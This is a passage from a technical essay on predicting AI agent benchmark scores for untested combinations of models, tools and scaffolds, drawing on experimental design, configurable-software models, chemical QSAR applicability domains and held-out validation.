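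Part of the failure may come from the no-tools test, in which the model made a single attempt, whereas with any tool it worked in a loop of up to 24 steps. If the loop itself raises the score, the single-tool prediction counts that gain three times and the pair prediction counts it one and a half times. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the agent the same loop and step limit in every test, including the one without tools.

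A single test of all three tools together would also give an estimate with a variance of σ². The pair design is useful when results for the pairs already exist, or when the evaluator wants estimates for every combination, because it predicts each of the four untested combinations with a variance of σ².

Testing only half the combinations, called a *fractional factorial* design, has a weakness. In the four tests, the translator is present exactly when the agent has either the compiler or search but not both, so any interaction between those two looks like an effect of the translator. In the Lean data, the four tests give the translator an effect of +6.5 points, but its true average over all eight combinations is +0.9. The whole difference comes from the overlap between the compiler and search.

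### Larger sets

The disadvantage of testing tools one at a time grows quickly with the number of tools. With k tools, the prediction for the full set is the sum of the k single-tool scores minus k − 1 times the no-tools score, so its variance is k + (k − 1)² times that of one test, or 57 times for eight tools. The evaluator could instead test the agent with no tools and then with every set that leaves out just one tool. The prediction is then the sum of those k leave-one-out scores, minus the no-tools score, all divided by k − 1. Its variance is (k + 1)/(k − 1)² times that of one test, or 0.18 times for eight tools, and it misses only 1/(k − 1) of each pairwise interaction, or one-seventh. Both plans take nine tests for eight tools, but the second predicts better because its tests are closer to the full set.

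*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports results that can be used to check such estimates. The study tested all 32 combinations of five components on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Only one component, called tool use, is a tool in the sense used here. The other four are blocks of instructions for the model to plan, keep notes, reason in steps or review its own work.

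Applying the two formulas to the published scores gives these predictions for all five components together:

| Model | Predicted from single components | Predicted from sets missing one | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.330 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.333 | 0.412 | 0.372 |

The second plan is much better for the smaller model, but for the larger one the two predictions are off by almost the same amount in opposite directions. Each score comes from one run of 100 questions, so two cases are not enough to confirm the advantage expected from the mathematics.

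Liu also repeated 16 combinations ten times each with the 8B model. Tool use alone averaged 0.233, while all five components together averaged 0.177 (p = 0.023). Nine other combinations that added instructions to tool use also had lower averages than tool use alone, and five of those nine differences were statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons.

This result does not generalize well. Tool use alone scored almost the same as all five components with the 70B model (0.369 and 0.372) and with Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.396 and 0.398). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even the 8B model did best with three components (0.43, compared with 0.22 for tool use alone). The agents had only four steps per question, too few for planning or note-taking to help much. Current agents use far stronger models on much longer tasks, and nobody has run this kind of experiment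 with them.

The study also shows how a prediction method can look better than it is. An additive model accounts for 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores for the 8B model, but the presence or absence of the tool-use component alone accounts for 86%. Agents without that component averaged 0.043, partly because it included the instructions for submitting an answer. Separating agents that could submit an answer properly from those that could not is easy, so the 91.6% figure is weak evidence of how well the additive model predicts the effects of the other four components.

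Adding a term for every pair of components made the predictions worse. The fit rose to 93.7%, but when Liu hid one score at a time and predicted it from the rest, the share of variation explained fell from 87% to 75%. With 16 numbers to estimate from 32 scores, the larger model was fitting noise. For example, in a single run, step-by-step reasoning and self-review each lowered the score when added to tool use, but adding both gave a score 0.126 above the additive prediction. Over ten runs, that gap shrank to 0.045.

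### Adding tools one at a time

Many studies add tools in sequence and report the score after each step. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek V3.2 on 50 hard Bridges puzzles, in which the player connects numbered islands with the right number of bridges. The agent started with one tool that placed bridges on an external board and another that drew the board as a grid of characters. The next tool listed how many bridges each island still needed, and later tools listed the legal moves and the groups of connected islands.

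| Tools | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Move and grid | 26% |
| Move, grid and bridge counts | 42% |
| The above and legal moves | 44% |
| The above and connected groups | 48% |
| The above and possible links between groups | 50% |

An evaluator who stopped after the first two tools would have concluded that tools hurt this agent. The model struggled to extract the state of the puzzle from a grid, and its score may have dropped because the grid tool gave it another grid to read. It called that tool an average of 12.5 times per puzzle. The bridge counts supplied the missing information directly, and the score rose by 16 points.

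The 16-point gain from the bridge counts applies only to that position in the sequence. With the move tool and bridge counts but no grid, the agent solved 46%, so adding the grid may have lowered its score by 4 points. With all the other tools present, removing the grid made no difference. The bridge counts would also be of little use without the move tool, because the external board would never change. A sequence tests only one order of adding the tools, and a different order would give each tool a different gain.

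The sample is also small. Each puzzle is worth 2 points, and each score has a standard error of about 7 points. The initial fall from 40% to 26% and the final 10-point advantage over no tools could both be due to chance. The rise from 26% to 50% is harder to attribute to chance.

### Covering arrays

Software testers often have thousands of possible combinations of settings and look for faults that appear only when two particular settings are used together. They use a *covering array*, a short list of tests that covers every pair of settings in all four ways: both on, both off, and each on without the other. The no-tools test and the three pairs in the Lean example form a covering array for three tools.

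For eight tools, labelled A to H, six tests are enough:

| Test | Tools switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H |
| 5 | B, D, F, G |
| 6 | C, E, F, H |

All tools are off in the first test. Each tool is on in three of the other five, and no two tools are on in the same three. Any two tools are therefore both on in at least one test, because 3 + 3 is more than 5, and each is also on at least once while the other is off. The same design works for up to ten tools with only six tests, although ten tools have 1,024 possible combinations.

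This guarantees that every pair of tools has been tried together. If two tools always crash the agent when both are available, the agent will crash in at least one test. The tests may still miss faults that require three tools, or that appear only on some tasks or some runs. A low score in Test 2 also doesn't show which pair is responsible, because that test contains 15 pairs.

The six tests in the covering array are also too few to predict scores, because an additive model for eight tools has nine unknowns (the score without tools and the gain from each tool). Including every pairwise interaction raises the unknowns to 37. A balanced fractional factorial design with 16 tests can estimate the eight gains without mixing them up with pairwise interactions. If the additive model holds, the prediction from this design for any combination has 9/16 of the variance of a single test score. But the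 design cannot separate all 28 pairwise interactions from one another. An evaluator can sensibly run the six tests first to find outright failures, then run a larger design if someone needs an estimate of the score.

### Lessons from configurable software

The closest precedent for this kind of prediction comes from research on programs such as databases and video encoders. Their users can switch many options on or off, and developers cannot measure the speed of every combination. Siegmund, Grebhahn and colleagues addressed the problem in *Performance-Influence Models for Highly Configurable Systems* (2015). A performance-influence model is a formula that gives a program's speed as the sum of a base value, the effects of individual options and a few selected interactions. For an invented backup program, it might be

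seconds = 100 + 20 × encryption + 50 × compression − 15 × encryption × compression,

where each option is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The last term applies only when both are on, and reflects the fact that compressed files leave less data to encrypt. The predicted time with both options is 155 seconds.

To keep the formula short, the method starts with the base value and adds the term that most reduces the error on the measured configurations. It then repeats the search, which now includes interactions involving options already in the formula, and stops when another term would bring little improvement. This works if only a few of the many possible interactions matter, which is often true of software. In an earlier study (2012) of six real programs, Siegmund and colleagues reported an average prediction accuracy of 95%.

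A formula of this kind describes the Lean results well:

faithful translations (%) = 22.1 + 37.9 × compiler + 12.4 × search − 11.1 × compiler × search.

It leaves out the translator but comes within 2.4 points of all eight scores. Fitting the same terms without the three-tool score predicts 62.0% for that combination, only 1.5 points too high. This is much closer than the 79.25% and 68.5% from the four-test designs, but it required seven tests, and the choice of terms benefited from hindsight.

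Agents are harder to predict than ordinary programs because an agent can ignore a tool or use it badly, whereas a software option takes effect whenever it is on. The effect of a tool therefore depends partly on how often the model calls it, so evaluators should record the number of calls along with the score.

Agent scores are also much noisier than most measurements of a program's speed. Estimating an interaction between two tools takes four scores: with neither tool, with each one alone, and with both. If pass rates are around 50% and the errors are independent, the standard error of the interaction is 100/√n points, where n is the number of tasks per test. With 100 tasks it is 10 points, so an interaction of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 400 tasks it is 5 points. Using the same tasks in all four tests reduces the error somewhat. An evaluator who checks all 28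 pairs among eight tools should still expect one or two to look significant by chance.

To adapt the method to agents, an evaluator could therefore choose most of the interactions before fitting the formula, though the accuracy of this proposal on agents is unknown. The evaluator would first read the logs to see what limits success, then list the pairs of tools that draw on the same information and the pairs in which one tool needs the other. The formula would start with only those interactions. Most tests should use combinations that differ from the intended one by a single tool, and each listed pair should be tested both together and apart. For the Lean agent, an evaluator could have listed the compiler and search as a pair before running any tests, because both query the same library.

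## Judging whether a new configuration lies within the tested range

The additive model gives a prediction for any pairing of a tested model with a tested scaffold. Its prediction for Qwen3.8-27B in Goose was almost 32 points too high, but nothing in the output distinguished it from predictions that were off by 2. An evaluator who attaches a typical error to a prediction therefore has to judge whether that error applies to the configuration. Chemists, who have long faced the same problem, call the range in which a model's stated error holds its *applicability domain*.

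### Predicting toxicity from structure

Laboratory tests of a chemical's toxicity are slow and expensive, so many regulations accept predictions instead in some circumstances. The predictions come from quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which are formulas or programs fitted to chemicals with known test results. Their inputs, called *descriptors*, are features of a molecule, such as the groups of atoms it contains or how readily it dissolves in fat. A QSAR model fitted to one family of chemicals will usually return a number for a chemical from another family, but that number may be worthless.

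In November 2004, a committee of the OECD, an organisation of 38 industrialised countries, agreed that a QSAR model for regulatory use should have:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact property it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined applicability domain
4. suitable measures of how well it fits known data and predicts new data
5. an explanation of the mechanism behind its predictions, if possible.

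Experience showed that a model could meet all five conditions and still give unacceptable predictions for some chemicals. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four principles for judging a single prediction:

1. The input is correct and describes the actual substance.
2. The substance is within the model's applicability domain.
3. The prediction is reliable. For example, an assessor can reproduce it, and the model does well on similar substances.
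4. The outcome is fit for the regulatory purpose.

Assessors split each principle into smaller items, give each item a weight, and rate its uncertainty as low, medium or high. *Assessment of (Q)SAR predictions and results* (Gissi, 2023) illustrates the ratings with an eight-carbon amine. The uncertainty is low if the model predicts similar amines with six to ten carbons well. It is medium if the only similar amines with data have three to six carbons, even if the model predicts them well, and high if the model misclassifies a close relative. An acceptable prediction should have low or medium uncertainty on every item of high weight.

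The domain has no sharp boundary. Under the OECD framework, assessors should set aside predictions for substances that are clearly outside it, unless there is a good reason to keep them. For substances near the boundary, or whose position is unclear, assessors should decide based on the evidence of reliability. They can also accept a prediction from outside the domain if new data show that the model does well on similar substances there.

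Two of the framework's warnings apply equally to agents. Some models predict toxicity by checking for harmful fragments, so a prediction of "not toxic" may only mean that the model has no data on one of the substance's fragments. A reliable prediction can also be useless for a decision. If a rule depends on whether a substance's solubility is above or below 0.10 mg per litre, an uncertain prediction of 0.09 does not establish which side of the threshold it is on.

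### Ways to draw the boundary

The OECD does not prescribe a method for defining the domain. A small invented example shows how four common methods work. An evaluator has tested five scaffolds and described each by its number of tools and its cap on tokens per run:

| | Tools | Token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold 1 | 2 | 0.5 million |
| Scaffold 2 | 4 | 0.25 million |
| Scaffold 3 | 6 | 1 million |
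| Scaffold 4 | 8 | 4 million |
| Scaffold 5 | 10 | 2 million |

The evaluator wants to predict scores for two new scaffolds, each with 10 tools. One is capped at 4 million tokens and the other at 0.25 million.

**Descriptor ranges.** The simplest check is whether every descriptor lies between the lowest and highest tested values. Both new scaffolds pass. But the tested scaffolds with many tools all had high caps, so nobody has tested anything like 10 tools with a cap of 0.25 million. Checking each descriptor separately does not reveal such gaps.

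**Leverage.** This measures how far a new point lies from the centre of the tested ones, allowing for descriptors that rise and fall together:

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x.

X is a table with one row per tested scaffold. It has a column of ones and a column for each descriptor, with the token cap entered as a logarithm so that each doubling counts equally. The column x holds the same entries for the new scaffold, and the prime means swapping rows and columns. With a single descriptor, the formula becomes

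h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / (sum of squared distances of the tested values from their mean),

where n is the number of tested scaffolds. The leverages of the tested points always add up to p, the number of columns in X, so their average is p/n. Chemists usually treat three times this average, 3p/n, as a warning level. Here it is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8.

**Nearest-neighbour dissimilarity.** Mahoney (2023), in *waywiser*, describes a method that Meyer and Pebesma developed for maps, where a model fitted in one region often has to predict another. It divides the distance from the new point to its nearest tested neighbour by the average distance between tested points:

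dissimilarity = distance to nearest neighbour / mean distance between all pairs.

The method first puts the descriptors on a common scale and weights them by their importance to the predictions. Meyer and Pebesma set the cut-off at the 75th percentile of the tested points' dissimilarities plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

**Kernel density.** Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, place a small hill over every tested point and add up the hills. The total height, or density, is large where tested points are crowded and zero where there are none nearby. The dissimilarity is

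d = 1 − (density at the new point) / (highest density at any tested point),

which runs from 0 in the most crowded area to 1 in empty space. The cut-off depends on observed errors. The evaluator hides some known results, predicts them, labels each prediction good or bad, and chooses the value of d that best separates the two groups.

In the example, let one unit of distance be two extra tools or one doubling of the token cap, give both descriptors equal weight, and let each hill extend 3 units. The results are:

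| | 10 tools, 4 million tokens | 10 tools, 0.25 million tokens | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor ranges | Inside | Inside | Lowest and highest tested values |
| Leverage | 0.64 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour dissimilarity | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.48 or 0.84 |
| Kernel dissimilarity | 0.32 | 0.96 | Set from observed errors |

All the methods except the range check separate the two scaffolds. The nearest-neighbour method has two cut-offs because statistical programs define percentiles in slightly different ways. The difference would hardly matter with thousands of points, but with five it moves the cut-off from 0.48 to 0.84. The lower cut-off would exclude Scaffold 3, which the evaluator has tested.

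Each method also has a weakness. Leverage is lowest at the centre of the data, even if no tested configuration lies there. A nearest-neighbour measure treats a point near one isolated test much like a point near many tests. Schultz and colleagues chose kernel density partly because it avoids both problems, but its results depend on the kernel width.

### Which method works best

Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, compared several measures on five public datasets, including house prices, wine quality and the energy efficiency of buildings. For each measure, they sorted the test cases from most to least familiar and accepted them in that order until the average error reached a limit. A better measure lets more cases through. These are approximate averages over the five datasets:

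| Measure | Cases accepted |
|---|---|
| Spread of predictions from an ensemble | 62% |
| Leverage | 48% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 46% |
| Mean distance to the five nearest neighbours | 46% |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 25% |

The best-performing measure was disagreement within an ensemble, which doesn't use distances. An ensemble is a set of models fitted to different random samples of the same data, and if their predictions for a case disagree, the case is probably hard to predict. Distance to the single nearest neighbour, the basis of Meyer and Pebesma's method, did much worse than the other two distance measures in the table. The rankings also varied between datasets. Leverage came first on California house prices, where it let through 68% of cases, but it let through only 27% on the energy and wine data.

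Schultz and colleagues tested kernel density on four sets of materials data and one artificial set, using four types of model. They grouped test cases by dissimilarity and looked for a cut-off that would separate the groups the model predicted better than a simple average from those it did not. A cut-off separated these groups perfectly in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and model type. Results for individual cases were weaker. On the superconductor data, the best cut-off for three of the four model types accepted every case, so it gave no warning. The weaker individual results matter for agents because an evaluator usually wants to know about one configuration, not the average of a group.

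The ShellBench table, which covers 11 models and five scaffolds, allows the same comparison for agents. If any one score is missing, its leverage under the additive model is 0.375, below the warning level of 0.83. All 55 predictions therefore count as well inside the domain, although their errors reached 11 points, so leverage cannot be used to tell good predictions from bad ones.

The spread of predictions is a better indicator, at least for GPT-6 Astra. Adding another model's gain or loss in Claude Code to Astra's average elsewhere gives a prediction of Astra's score in Claude Code. The predictions based on each of the other ten models have a standard deviation of 6.1 points, compared with 2.0 points for OpenClaw. The additive model missed Astra's actual score by 7.2 points in Claude Code and by 0.9 in OpenClaw. These are only two cases, but the calculation needs no data beyond the existing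 table.

The same warning sign appeared on CORE-Bench, where the predictions for Claude Opus 4.5 from two related models were 28 points apart and both far too low.

### Computing resources

Some descriptors are easy to forget because they describe the machine rather than the agent. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and changed only the computing resources. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic tested six settings, from a strict one that stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the recommendation to one with no cap.

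The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the most generous (p < 0.01). The rise was not steady:

- Between the recommended amount and three times that amount, failures caused by the computing system fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the pass rate changed by no more than chance would explain. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.
- Between three times the recommended amount and no cap, these failures fell by only 1.6 points more, while the pass rate rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

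An evaluator with scores at one and three times the recommended resources could safely estimate the score at twice that level. But extending the nearly flat trend between those points to a machine with no resource cap would miss most of the later gain, because a different mechanism drives the gains beyond the tested range.

The effect of resource limits can also depend on the model. In one task that requires fitting a statistical network, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under tight limits, the installation runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. Anthropic found that extra resources helped all of the Claude models it tried, but by different amounts.

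The effect also depends on the tasks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten runs each, raising memory to five times the baseline increased scores by only 1.5 points. The company advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings match. It also recommends that benchmarks publish, for each task, both the resources guaranteed to a run and the level at which the system stops the run.

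### Describing a configuration

To use any of these methods on agents, an evaluator needs a list of descriptors, and published reports often leave out the necessary details. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose that every benchmark result come with a "Harness Card". The card covers seven areas:

- where the agent runs and its limits
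- its tools
- how it manages context
- how it schedules steps and retries
- what it logs
- how it checks its work
- what it has permission to do.

Their experiment suggests that several of these belong on the list. They ran three models of similar strength in three versions of a scaffold, twice each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first version had no context compression, retries or checks. The second compressed the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The third also checked the agent's work, detected loops and could return to an earlier state. Every model improved at both steps, by 8.5 to 13 points in total, while switching models within one version changed the score by at most 5 points.

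The experiment cannot show which feature mattered, because each version changed several at once. The small differences between models were also to be expected, since Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models with similar scores. Liu and Han found that the minimal mini-SWE-agent did about as well as Claude Code on tasks from the same benchmark. One possible reason for the different results is that Zhang, Xu and colleagues allowed only 50 steps per task, so an agent that wasted steps was more likely to run out.

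The following list is a proposal. It combines the Harness Card with the causes of large differences in earlier experiments.

| Descriptor | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Names, descriptions, request formats and which tools are on together | Tools can duplicate, depend on or crowd out one another |
| Context management | Window size, what happens when it fills, and whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning | The same change added 36 points with a small window and 3 with a large one |
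| Subagents | Number, roles and shared information | Extra copies of a model can plan or review work, but also use more tokens |
| Retries and checks | What triggers a retry, how many are allowed, and who checks the result | A rule that stops repeated actions hurts only models that repeat themselves |
| Token, step and time limits | The cap, and what happens when a run reaches it | Some scaffolds use 40 times as many tokens as others |
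| Computing resources | Guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power | Scores rose by 6 points on one benchmark |
| Training | Whether the developer trained the model with this scaffold or its tool formats | Some models call tools that they learned in training but no longer have |
| Version and connection | Exact software version, and the interface between scaffold and model | A faulty connection can look like a weak scaffold |

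Declared settings do not reveal everything about how a scaffold behaves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also define three quantities that evaluators could measure from logs. The first is how often a run recovers from an error within a given number of steps. The second is the share of relevant files, tests and instructions still in the prompt at each step. The third is the number of steps between the scaffold detecting an error and the model receiving a correction. The researchers did not measure these quantities in their own experiment, so nobody knows yet how well they would predict scores. The quantities could be useful descriptors because two scaffolds with different code may behave alike.

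### A checklist for agents

Evaluators could turn the OECD principles into a checklist for agent scores, though this too is a proposal, and nobody has tested its accuracy. The five principles for models apply to the prediction method. An evaluator should state exactly which score the method predicts, publish the formula and data, list the tested values of each descriptor, report the errors on held-out results, and explain the main effects from logs where possible. The four principles for predictions apply to the particular configuration.

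Suppose an evaluator has run every pairing of six models and five coding scaffolds on the same 200 tasks, except Model F in Scaffold 5. The additive prediction for that pairing is a 58% pass rate. Held-out predictions for the other pairings were off by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. A customer wants to run Model F in Scaffold 5 with a cap of 500,000 tokens, half the lowest cap in the tests, and needs a pass rate of at least 45%.

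The evaluator weights each item before looking at the prediction, then rates its uncertainty. Uncertainty is low if the tests cover the customer's setting, medium if they do not quite cover it but other evidence limits the likely effect, and high if there is no such evidence.

| Item | Weight | Finding | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct input* | | | |
| Version and connection | High | Same as in the tests | Low |
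| *Within the domain* | | | |
| Tools | High | Same three tools | Low |
| Context management | High | Same window and same summaries | Low |
| Subagents | High | None, as in the tests | Low |
| Retries and checks | Medium | Same rules | Low |
| Token, step and time limits | High | Token cap is half the lowest tested | Medium |
| Computing resources | Medium | Twice the recommended memory, and tests covered one to three times | Low |
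| Training | High | Scaffold 5 uses the tool formats that Model F learned | Low |
| *Reliable prediction* | | | |
| Similar pairings | High | Predictions for the two most similar models in Scaffold 5 missed by 2 and 4 points | Low |
| Agreement between methods | Medium | Additive model gives 58%, Model F's own average gives 54% | Medium |
| *Fit for purpose* | | | |
| Precision needed | High | Even a large miss would leave the score above 45% | Low |

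The token cap would normally be rated high because it is outside the tested range, but the evaluator lowers the rating after checking Model F's logs from the other four scaffolds. Only 3% of its runs in those scaffolds succeeded after using more than 500,000 tokens, so the lower cap should reduce its success rate by about 3 percentage points at most, if Model F uses tokens at a similar rate in Scaffold 5.

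The configuration is *outside* the domain if any high-weight item has high uncertainty, *borderline* if the highest uncertainty among those items is medium, and *inside* if they all have low uncertainty. Model F in Scaffold 5 is borderline because of the token cap.

The customer can still use the estimate, because subtracting 3 points for the cap and 7 for the largest held-out miss leaves 48%, above the required 45%. If the customer needed 55%, the estimate would not be precise enough to tell whether the configuration met that requirement.

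Small changes to the plan would change the verdict. If the cap were 1 million tokens, the configuration would be inside the domain. If the customer added subagents, which none of the tests included, it would be outside, and the held-out error of 3 points would no longer be a reasonable guide to the prediction's accuracy.

Many published scores come with too little documentation to reach a verdict. Gissi lists "documentation insufficient" as a possible outcome for chemicals, separate from rejection. Evaluators of agents need the same option, since a report that omits the context window or the token cap leaves a heavily weighted item blank.

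### What does not carry over from chemistry

Chemists have far more data than agent evaluators. One industrial dataset in a recent QSAR study had measurements for about 22,000 compounds, while the largest complete tables of agent scores cover five to seven scaffolds. With eight descriptors and a constant, the data matrix in the leverage formula has nine columns, so the formula cannot be computed with fewer than nine scaffolds. Five scaffolds are also too few to estimate which descriptors matter most. The proposed checklist therefore goes through the descriptors one by one and leaves their weights to the evaluator's judgement.

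Chemists also have standard ways to describe a molecule. A common one lists the small fragments it contains, so software can calculate how many fragments two molecules share. Agents have no equivalent, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues name a principled distance between configurations as an open problem. Without one, any calculated distance depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether adding a subagent is a bigger change than halving the token cap.

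Small edits to a scaffold can also have large effects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected reports of this from software developers. In one, reducing an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. In another, changing the context format and tool definitions raised a model's coding score about tenfold. These reports fit the earlier evidence on tool formats and faulty connections, though they are not controlled experiments. For chemicals, the OECD framework also warns that overall similarity is not enough, because one fragment may be vital for one property and irrelevant for another. Chemists often know which fragments are dangerous, but an evaluator may learn that a line of code matters only after a run fails.

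Known failures give a rough idea of what the checklist would catch. It would have placed GPT-6 Astra's move between the two ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds outside the tested range, because the scaffolds treat earlier reasoning differently. For Qwen3.8-27B in Goose, every item about the scaffold might have looked fine. But Qwen had already scored more than 20 points below its usual level in another scaffold, Nanobot, so the item on similar pairings would have raised the uncertainty. The checklist would probably have missed OpenCode's unexplained 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on hard coding tasks. Warning signs are also easier to spot when the result is already known.

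### Does modern machine learning need a domain?

Variational AI's *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks* argues that the need for applicability domains reflects the weakness of older methods. The company, which sells AI for drug discovery, accepts that QSAR models get worse as molecules become less familiar. In its tests, the typical error in predicted potency grew from about threefold near known molecules to tenfold or more far from them. But image recognition shows no such pattern. ResNeXt, an image classifier, chose the right one of 1,000 categories for 81% of test images, and its accuracy did not depend on how closely an image's pixels matched those of a training image. Variational AI concludes that better algorithms and more data should widen applicability domains in chemistry too.

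The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Two photographs of cats can have completely different pixels, so pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images show similar things. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a better measure of similarity would predict errors. ResNeXt also learned from about a million images, and no method can learn as much about scaffolds from five examples.

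The objection also conflates the language model's ability to generalise with that of the evaluator's formula. A model may do very well with a scaffold it has never encountered, but the formula can still fail to predict its score. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 did well in Claude Code, but the predictions were wrong. An applicability domain for agent scores concerns how well the formula generalises.

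A domain marks where the stated error stops being trustworthy, not where prediction becomes impossible. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, tested this distinction on chemical data. They used methods that give each prediction its own uncertainty, such as a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. These methods assume that new chemicals resemble the old ones, so they tested the methods on chemicals from later dates or different structural families. They then sorted the new chemicals into those inside and outside the domain by structural similarity alone.

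In most cases, the stated uncertainties were less accurate outside the domain than inside it, so they could not be relied on to show how much worse the predictions outside were. Hosni and colleagues do not claim that their method is the best for every dataset, and nobody has repeated the experiment with agents.

For an agent outside the tested range, the evaluator can still report the additive prediction as a best guess, but without the 3-point error that held for the tested pairings. Estimating the error for the new configuration requires results from that configuration or from others that share its unfamiliar feature.

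## Checking predictions against results held back

A held-out test shows how wrong a prediction is likely to be, but only for predictions of the same kind. A method that accurately predicts another run of a familiar agent may be useless for a scaffold nobody has tried. The evaluator therefore has to hold out results in the same pattern as the missing ones.

### What to hide

A predictor can do well on runs held back at random and still be unable to predict results for a new scaffold, which is the prediction the evaluator needs. For example, the predictor could be a list of every tested configuration's average score. If the evaluator holds back a random tenth of the runs, the list predicts them well because the remaining runs include the same configurations on the same tasks, but it has no entry for a new scaffold.

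The table shows how the error changes with what the evaluator hides, using the ShellBench scores of 11 models in five scaffolds.

| Claim to check | Results to hide | Prediction | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tested configuration would score the same again | One of its three attempts | Average of the other two attempts | About 2 |
| A score for a new pairing | One pairing | Additive model | 3.4 |
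| A score in a new scaffold | Every score from one scaffold | The model's average in the other four | 3.1 |
| A score for a new model | Every score from one model | The other ten models' average in the same scaffold | 14.3 |

The error of about 2.0 points for a repeated attempt is an estimate, based on the typical standard deviation that Koc and colleagues report between a configuration's three attempts.

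Hiding all of one scaffold's results increases the prediction error only a little, because the five scaffolds have similar averages. Hiding a model's results increases it far more, since the models' averages run from 19% to 63%. The error of 14.3 points is for an evaluator who knows nothing about the hidden model, but an evaluator would usually know something about a new model, such as its scores on other benchmarks. The evaluator also has to hide every version of the model, because predicting its scores at high reasoning effort is not a test on a new model if its scores at low effort remain in the data.

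Claims about future models or scaffolds call for another split, in which the evaluator hides all results after a certain date. The CORE-Bench scores of four Claude models show the difference. An evaluator could hide Sonnet 4's score in Claude Code and predict it by taking the other three models' average gain from moving to Claude Code and adding it to Sonnet 4's score in the older scaffold. This predicts about 48%, 1 point above the actual 47%. But that average includes the 36-point gain of Opus 4.5, a later model. Predicting Opus 4.5's score the same way from the three earlier models gives about 49%, 29 points below the actual 78%.

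### The same problem on maps

Ecologists face a similar choice when they map something like forest biomass. They measure it at sample sites, then use satellite and climate data to predict it everywhere else. They often check the map with *cross-validation*, splitting the sites into groups, hiding each group in turn and predicting its values from the rest. Because sample sites tend to be clustered, a random split leaves most hidden sites close to a known one, while much of the map is far from any site.

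Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, collect examples of how much this matters. They measure accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

For a world map of nematodes (a kind of worm), random cross-validation gave an R² of 0.46, while a check that kept the held-out sites geographically apart from the training sites gave 0.19. For a world map of a leaf measurement, the figures were 0.62 and 0.30. In a study of forest biomass in central Africa, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the check.

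Agent results are clustered by scaffold, too. A leaderboard may contain thousands of runs from a handful of scaffolds, so a random split will put runs from every scaffold in both the fitting set and the held-out set.

Hiding too much data can also make the estimated error too high. When sample sites are spread evenly over a map, hiding whole regions creates larger gaps than the map really has. In simulations of biomass in the Amazon, Linnenbrink and colleagues found that hiding regions overestimated the error unless the samples were strongly clustered or the map covered a new area. They recommend choosing which sites to hide together so that the hidden sites are about as far from the known sites as the map's unsampled points are.

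Evaluators of agents have no standard measure of distance, but they can follow the same principle. If a customer will use the next version of a tested scaffold, a fair test is to hold out one version and predict its results from the earlier ones. If the customer's scaffold uses subagents and most of the tested ones do not, it is fairer to hold out every tested scaffold that uses them.

### Hiding a model or a scaffold

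*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested one predictor both on new models and on new scaffolds. The predictor is trained on other agents' finished runs on the same benchmark. After each step of a new run, it estimates the probability that the run will succeed and the probability that it will fail. If either reaches a chosen threshold, the program stops the run and records that outcome. This is easier than predicting a score from old results alone, because the predictor can use the start of every new run.

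One of the benchmarks had 89 command-line tasks and runs from 37 agents, with scaffolds that included Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. Shi and colleagues hid the runs of the agent being tested, but its model and scaffold could both still have appeared in the data in other combinations. So they also removed every run by the same model in one version of the test, and every run in the same scaffold in the other. The score error in the table is the average gap between an agent's true pass rate and the pass rate the program recorded.

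| Threshold | New model: steps saved | New model: score error (points) | New scaffold: steps saved | New scaffold: score error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50.3% | 4.4 | 39.8% | 4.9 |
| 0.80 | 43.4% | 4.0 | 28.9% | 3.6 |
| 0.85 | 35.4% | 3.2 | 17.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 25.4% | 2.1 | 7.0% | 0.8 |

The program is much less useful with a new scaffold than with a new model. At a threshold of 0.85, it saves half as many steps. The score error is also smaller, but only because the program stops fewer runs and lets the rest finish. At similar savings, the error is larger with a new scaffold (4.9 points while saving 39.8% of steps) than with a new model (4.0 points while saving 43.4%).

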